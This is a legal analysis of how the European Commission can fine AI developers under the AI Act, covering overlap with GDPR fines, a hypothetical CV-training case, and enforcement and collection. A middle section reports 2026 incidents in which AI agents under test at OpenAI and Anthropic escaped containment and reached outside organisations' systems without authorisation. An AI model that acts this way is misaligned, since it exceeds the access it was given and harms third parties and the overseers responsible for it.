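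In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court of Justice accepted that a competition authority may do this, but required it to cooperate with the data protection authorities. Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione (2026), summarises the steps. The competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the conduct. If so, it can't contradict that ruling, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. It must consult the data protection authority if the ruling is unclear, if a privacy case is pending, or if nobody has investigated and it suspects a breach.

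A court can annul a fine if the authority that imposed it failed to consult another regulator. Telepass, an Italian road-toll company, offered car insurance quotes through its app. In 2021 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined it €2 million for not properly telling customers that it obtained their data from insurers and used it commercially. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2024 because the authority had consulted the insurance and communications regulators but not the Garante.

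The competition authority appealed, arguing that no written rule required it to ask the Garante. The Corte di Cassazione rejected the appeal in June 2026, deriving this duty from the principle of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union. Strictly, it was deciding only whether the administrative court had invented a law, but it plainly approved of the result. *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* (Sarzana, 2026) adds that an authority can go ahead alone if the Garante raises no objection or doesn't answer within a reasonable time.

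The principle of sincere cooperation binds EU institutions as well as member states, so the Commission should follow similar steps. It should consult the privacy authority responsible for a developer before arguing that the developer mishandled a systemic risk because its training breached the GDPR. A fine that contradicted an existing privacy decision would be vulnerable in court. The Commission wouldn't need a privacy authority's view to find that a training summary was missing.

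### Recital 32

Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment, which mainly concerns AI systems on very large platforms and search engines, also deals with overlapping fines. ChatGPT is an example of such a system, since the Commission supervises it under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Assessment of these systems starts with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires.

Under Recital 32 of the European Union's amending law, authorities enforcing the AI Act should coordinate with those enforcing the DSA. They should use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. They should also take into account fines already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct under "other Union or national rules", which would include the GDPR.

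A recital can't create duties, so a developer couldn't have a fine annulled merely because the Commission had ignored this one. The developer would need to show a breach of the Charter or of an article. The recital also refers only to fines imposed "through a final decision", so it gives the Commission no guidance on a privacy fine that is still under appeal.

For AI systems, Article 75c supplies part of what the recital lacks. It applies the criteria in Article 99(7) to the Commission, including earlier fines by other authorities under other laws for the same act or omission. Article 101 has no such criterion, so when the Commission fines a model developer, its duty to consider an earlier privacy fine rests on the general requirement of proportionality.

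The consent rule for sharing information covers exchanges between the AI Act and the DSA, but not exchanges involving the GDPR. Article 75a, which is binding, reserves information from investigations of AI systems for use under the AI Act. But under Article 77(1b), market surveillance authorities must exchange information with bodies that protect fundamental rights where this is necessary to enforce either side's law. If the AI Office counts as a market surveillance authority here, the two provisions are in tension.

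The *Spanish banks* case (C-67/91, 1992), on competition law, suggests a way to reconcile them. The Court held that national authorities couldn't use confidential information from a Commission inquiry as evidence, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open their own case. A privacy authority that received a tip from the AI Office could then ask the developer for the same documents under the GDPR, so the restriction would delay a second case but not prevent it.

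### One training failure, three fines

A hypothetical developer has a turnover of €2 billion and its EU headquarters in Dublin. In 2028 it copies two million CVs from a recruitment website without checking how the site obtained them or what the applicants had agreed to. It uses the CVs to train a general-purpose model and a job-screening tool built on that model. By then, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the tool.

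| Fine | Breach | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Irish data protection authority, GDPR | No legal basis for using the CVs | 4% of turnover: €80 million |
| Commission, Article 101 | Published training summary omits the CVs | 3% of turnover: €60 million |
| Commission, Article 75c | No proper check of the origin and original purpose of the tool's training data | 3% of turnover: €60 million |

The maximums add up to €200 million, or 10% of turnover, and no EU law caps the total. In this scenario, the Irish fine comes first and becomes final.

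The GDPR fine and the Article 101 fine probably punish different facts, because using the CVs and publishing an incomplete summary are separate acts. If so, Article 50 wouldn't apply. The case would be closer if the Irish authority had also fined the developer for not telling applicants that it held their CVs, because both fines would then punish its silence about the same data. Their aims would still be complementary, since the GDPR requires the developer to inform the people whose data it uses, while the summary also helps copyright holders and others to enforce their rights. The Commission would have more difficulty showing coordination, because Article 101 doesn't require it to consult privacy authorities and a recital may not be a clear enough rule.

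The developer has a much better case against being fined under both the GDPR and Article 75c. Both fines punish it for using the same CVs without checking where they came from, so a court could well find that the facts are the same. The Commission would answer that the GDPR protects applicants' control over their data, while the AI Act protects job-seekers from unreliable or discriminatory tools. That argument is convincing for most of the rules on training data, but less so for the duty to check the original purpose of personal data, which closely resembles a data protection rule.

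If the court accepted that the aims differed, the Commission would still have to show that it had worked with the Irish authority, that it hadn't waited years to act, and that the two fines together were proportionate. Suppose the Irish fine was €40 million and the Commission would normally impose €30 million for the tool. If €55 million would be enough for the conduct as a whole, the Commission should impose only €15 million. The second fine may be larger than the first, as it was in *bpost*, if the total is proportionate.

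**The Article 101 fine and the Article 75c fine.** The Commission imposes both fines under the same law, so it would struggle to argue that they had complementary aims if the facts were the same. In this example the facts differ, because one fine concerns the summary and the other the tool. But the Commission might base the Article 101 fine on a failure to assess the risk that the CVs would make the model discriminate, and then fine the developer again because the CVs did make the tool discriminate. *Nordzucker* would then be a serious obstacle to the second fine.

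The Commission could reduce this danger by dealing with both breaches in a single decision. In *Mowi* (C-10/18 P, 2020), the Commission had fined a Norwegian salmon producer €10 million for failing to notify a takeover and another €10 million for completing it without approval. The Court held that the double punishment rule didn't apply, because the Commission had imposed both fines in one decision. The AI Act's separate procedures for models and systems make this harder but don't expressly forbid it. If the Commission issued two decisions on the same facts, the developer could accept the smaller fine, wait for it to become final and use it to challenge the larger one.

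## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents: the first test of the power

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached the systems of outside organisations without authorisation. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and may soon open formal proceedings, which would be the first under Article 101. By 6 December it hadn't accused either company of a breach. A fine would face obvious objections because the AI Act exempts much research and testing, and some of the conduct came before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began.

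### From voluntary documents to formal requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, but they weren't specifically about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored a model after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

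Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office used the title "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 of the AI Act has no voluntary stage, so the Commission could in principle fine a developer that didn't answer. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request before considering a fine. That would be safer for the Commission, because a developer could plausibly claim that the title made it think the first request was optional.

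The incidents led to separate requests in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the AI Office then asked for: every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. These are mostly questions of fact, which a company must answer even if the answers help to prove a case against it.

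Members of the scientific panel contributed some of the questions. Virkkunen had called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October, and the experts warned that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. That may be why the Commission asked about every containment failure, not only those the companies had disclosed. Virkkunen said the same day that existing EU rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

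On 14 October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She named neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and the subjects she listed were those of the August requests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* nevertheless took her statement as confirmation of an investigation into the two companies. The link to them came from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published that morning, and the Commission confirmed it in November.

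Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open proceedings that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The inquiry that the press calls an "investigation" could therefore still end without a formal case.

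Other developers have had similar incidents. Google disclosed one in September, and Virkkunen also mentioned Meta and independent testing organisations in her speech of 9 October. If the Commission pursued only OpenAI and Anthropic, they could complain of unequal treatment, but the EU courts don't usually let a company escape a fine because others have avoided one. The US government would find it harder than in the X case to present the inquiry as an attack on American companies. Bot Mutiny reports that, on the day of the Dublin speech, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents.

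### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research, so it would rarely help a company that develops models to sell access to them. Article 2(8) is a greater obstacle for the Commission because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 confirms that this exemption includes work on future products.

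Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped from a test. A Commission official, speaking on condition of anonymity, disagreed. The official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of the OpenAI incident, which involved the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face and affected customers in the EU.

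Scannell has the better argument on the wording. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business. It puts a system into service by supplying it for first use, or using it itself, for the system's intended purpose. An agent's escape fits neither description. Harming companies in a market isn't the same as selling in that market, and a court would be reluctant to treat the two alike when a penalty depends on the difference.

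The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in "real world conditions". An agent that acts on another company's live systems is operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which the developer runs to collect data and check compliance. An accident during a model test fits that definition poorly.

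According to Euronews, the Commission compares the OpenAI incident to a virus escaping from a lab. The comparison doesn't help the Commission much. The EU regulates laboratories that work with genetically modified microorganisms under a separate law, Directive 2009/41, which requires them to contain the organisms and report accidents whether or not anyone plans to sell the organisms. The AI Act has no equivalent rules for AI laboratories.

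A developer that benefits from the exemption can still face other legal consequences. Article 2(8) requires research to comply with the rest of EU law, and national laws on computer crime and compensation also apply. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, notes that manufacturers facing claims under the Product Liability Directive can plead that they never meant the product to leave their control. He asks whether this defence should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, wants new liability rules to fill the gap left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. He discusses this with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

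### Duties before a model reaches the market

The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks across a model's "entire lifecycle", beginning with its main training run. Article 55 supports this view because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. A developer must also notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends.

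Recital 97, however, states that the duties of model providers should apply once their models are on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer is still using for research or prototyping. Gori, who describes the Act as "product legislation", told Soares that experts hadn't agreed on how the AI Office could use its powers on a model that its developer was still testing.

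The two sets of provisions are compatible if the duties apply only once a model is released but then also cover its earlier development. A developer that releases a model would then have to be able to show that it managed the risks throughout development. If it never releases the model, it would have no duties under Article 55. This is probably the most natural interpretation, but it would let a developer avoid liability by abandoning a model that had caused harm during testing.

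Whether Article 2(8) applies may therefore depend largely on what counts as the same model. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions that a developer builds from the same main training run as part of one model's lifecycle. If OpenAI tested an agent based on a new version of a model that it already sold in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market, so Article 2(8) didn't apply to the test. OpenAI could answer that the guidelines don't bind the courts and that the version under test was a different product.

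This argument could also work against the Commission. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. If a new version is legally the same model as one released in early 2025, its developer could claim the extra time. The Commission would want to show that the training run was recent enough for the current duties to apply, but that an earlier version had already reached the market.

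### Charging a weak risk assessment instead

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That charge would conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes research on a model before it is placed on the market. The Commission would do better to charge the developer with failing to properly assess the risks of a model that people in the EU could already use.

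Suppose a developer releases a model in September 2026. In July, a closely related version had escaped from a test, but the developer didn't consider whether the same thing could happen again when it assessed the released model's risks. The breach is that the developer poorly assessed a marketed model, and the July incident is only evidence of it. Article 2(8) exempts testing from the Act, but it doesn't require the Commission to ignore what a test revealed.

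Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, suggests checking whether companies have kept their promises under the Code of Practice. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. Breaking a promise under the code isn't itself an offence, but it would be useful evidence, because the companies couldn't easily claim they didn't know what good practice required.

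The developers would have a reasonable defence. Safety tests are meant to discover dangerous behaviour, so an incident during one doesn't prove that the developer managed risk badly. A company that found the problem, disclosed it and changed its procedures may have done what Article 55 requires. The Commission's case would be stronger if the company had ignored an earlier warning, such as a previous escape.

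According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier testing incident, in May 2026. If OpenAI knew in May that its test environment could fail, a similar failure that summer would be harder to excuse.

The missing report could also support a separate charge, because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems and lists the harms that count, such as death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI could argue that unauthorised access alone doesn't qualify. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches more clearly, but it can't widen the legal definition.

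| Possible charge | Does the testing exemption apply? | Does timing cause a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a test agent reach outside systems | Probably, if the model wasn't on the market | Yes, if the incident ended before 2 August 2026 |
| Inadequate risk assessment of a marketed model | No | Not for the period after 2 August |
| Failure to report the May incident | Disputed | Yes, unless the failure continued after 2 August |
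| Misleading answers to the October requests | No | No |

The charge in the last row would be the easiest to prove if the facts supported it, but by early December nobody had reported that either company's answers were misleading. A developer might object that the Commission can't demand information about activities outside the Act. That objection would probably fail if the questions helped the Commission find out whether the exemption applied or whether a marketed model was safe. A developer that disputes the Act's reach should therefore answer the questions and reserve its legal position.

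### Conduct before August 2026

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, and the fining power began a year later. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, so the incident happened when the duties were in force but before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them.

Under Article 49 of the Charter, an authority can't impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. Large fines on model developers almost certainly count as criminal for this purpose. Before 2 August 2026 the fine under Article 101 was zero, so a developer has a strong argument that the Commission can't fine it for a breach that ended before that date.

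The Commission could reply that developers had fair warning, because the Act, published in July 2024, set the maximum fine and the date on which the power to fine would begin. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), a case about a heating-pipe cartel, the Court of Justice let the Commission apply stricter fining guidelines to conduct that predated them, because companies could have foreseen that fines might rise. But the Commission already had the power to fine when those companies broke the law, and the new guidelines stayed within the existing ceiling. In July 2026, the Commission could not yet fine developers, who could foresee only that its power to do so would begin in August.

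The Commission could, however, fine a developer for a breach that continued after 2 August, for example if the developer still hadn't carried out an adequate risk assessment on 3 August. It is disputed whether the Commission may count the months before that date when it considers how long the breach lasted.

*Toshiba* (C-17/10, 2012) suggests that it shouldn't. The Court held that EU competition law didn't apply to a cartel's effects in the Czech Republic before that country joined the EU in May 2004. It divided the conduct at the date when the law began to apply, even though the cartel was a single continuous arrangement. That case concerned the ban itself, whereas developers already had binding duties before August 2026. Even so, dividing the conduct at August 2026 would be the safest approach to penalties.

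Suppose a developer sold a model from the start of February 2026 without an adequate risk assessment, and corrected the problem at the end of October. The breach lasted nine months, but the Commission should base the fine on the last three. It could still use documents from the first six months to show that the developer knew about the problem.

It is less clear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for failing to report the May incident. OpenAI could argue that the breach was complete once the reporting deadline passed. The Commission could argue that the duty continues until the company files the report, because the AI Office needs the information even if it arrives late. The second view fits the purpose of the duty better, but it would expose a developer to a fine for an omission that began before fines were possible. The Commission could have avoided the dispute by asking for the report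 after 2 August and fining any refusal.

### Staff and money for the first case

The AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suits a case about escaped agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support.

The number of legal and compliance staff may be the tighter constraint. The office had 34 in July, and by the end of August it was already asking more than 30 companies about copyright, in addition to its safety requests to the leading developers. A contested case would require lawyers to spend months reviewing technical documents, preparing the file and answering objections while the office continued its work on the other companies.

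In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing risks from general-purpose models. That could pay for useful tests, but it is little compared with what the largest developers spend on their own research. The AI Act also doesn't make model developers pay for their own supervision, whereas the Digital Services Act requires this of the largest platforms.

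The scientific panel adds expertise that the Commission would struggle to recruit. Most of its members work in academia, and the Commission appoints them for renewable terms of 24 months. Some have worked for the developers, such as Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. That experience is valuable when the panel suggests questions for a request, but OpenAI or its competitors could question a former employee's impartiality if that person later evaluated OpenAI's models for a fining case.

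Benifei told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers it needed but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that information requests alone aren't enough to enforce the Act. Both want the Commission to act more forcefully, but losing its first case for lack of preparation would make that harder. Spending a few extra months establishing which models were on the market, and when, would be a sensible risk. The Commission would have less excuse for delay if the replies showed that unsafe testing was continuing.

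### Authorised representatives

The authorised representative of a developer based outside the EU checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation. The representative also keeps a copy for ten years and gives information to the AI Office on request. Some developers hire a specialist firm for this, such as Mätzler's firm, Prighter.

The Commission can contact a provider's representative about a breach. But Article 101 allows fines on providers and doesn't mention their representatives, so it would be difficult to make a representative, such as a small firm in Dublin or Vienna, pay for an American or Chinese developer's breach.

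Article 54 also requires a representative to end its mandate and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. This warns the Commission, but it could also remove the developer's only EU contact just as a case begins. The developer would have to appoint a replacement to keep selling its model lawfully.

### Collecting a fine through national courts

Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can have its fines enforced in any member state. If OpenAI refused to pay a fine and had assets in Ireland, the process would run as follows:

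1. The Commission would present its decision to the authority that Ireland has designated for this purpose.
2. That authority would check only that the decision was genuine, and attach an enforcement order.
3. The Commission would ask the competent Irish court or enforcement officers to seize assets under Irish civil procedure.
4. OpenAI could complain to an Irish court about the way they carried out the seizure, but only the EU courts could suspend enforcement or annul the fine.

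An appeal doesn't automatically postpone payment. In competition cases, companies usually pay provisionally or give the Commission a bank guarantee while they challenge the fine. A guarantee from a sound European bank largely solves the collection problem, because the Commission can collect from the bank if the company loses and refuses to pay.

The Commission must also name the right company in its decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries in Dublin, but a subsidiary's bank account doesn't belong to its American parent. If the decision named only the parent, the Commission might have to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, money that European customers owed the parent directly, or the parent's EU trade marks. It would be easier to name both, as the Commission did with X's Irish subsidiary and its parents. Each company could then argue that it wasn't the provider.

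Article 299 has no force outside the EU. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and California's law on foreign money judgments excludes fines. The Commission would therefore be unlikely to collect a fine from OpenAI's or Anthropic's assets in San Francisco. But both companies have too many European customers to ignore a fine safely.

A developer with few EU assets might take the risk. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, shows how hard fines can be to collect. Privacy authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. France imposed an additional €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't complied with its earlier order. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, it said it was investigating whether it could hold the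 company's directors personally liable. Article 101 doesn't give the Commission an express power to fine directors.

The Commission's best leverage over such a developer is access to the EU market. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer restrict or withdraw its model, which may cost the developer more than the fine if it has many paying users in Europe. Pandit considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but warns that a company can claim to have fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggests that regulators also specify safeguards, such as limits on internet access until the company fixes its safety problems.

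Neither measure would achieve much against a developer that releases its model's weights for free and has no office, bank account or customers in the EU. The Commission could adopt and publish a fine, but it would have no assets to seize or sales to stop.
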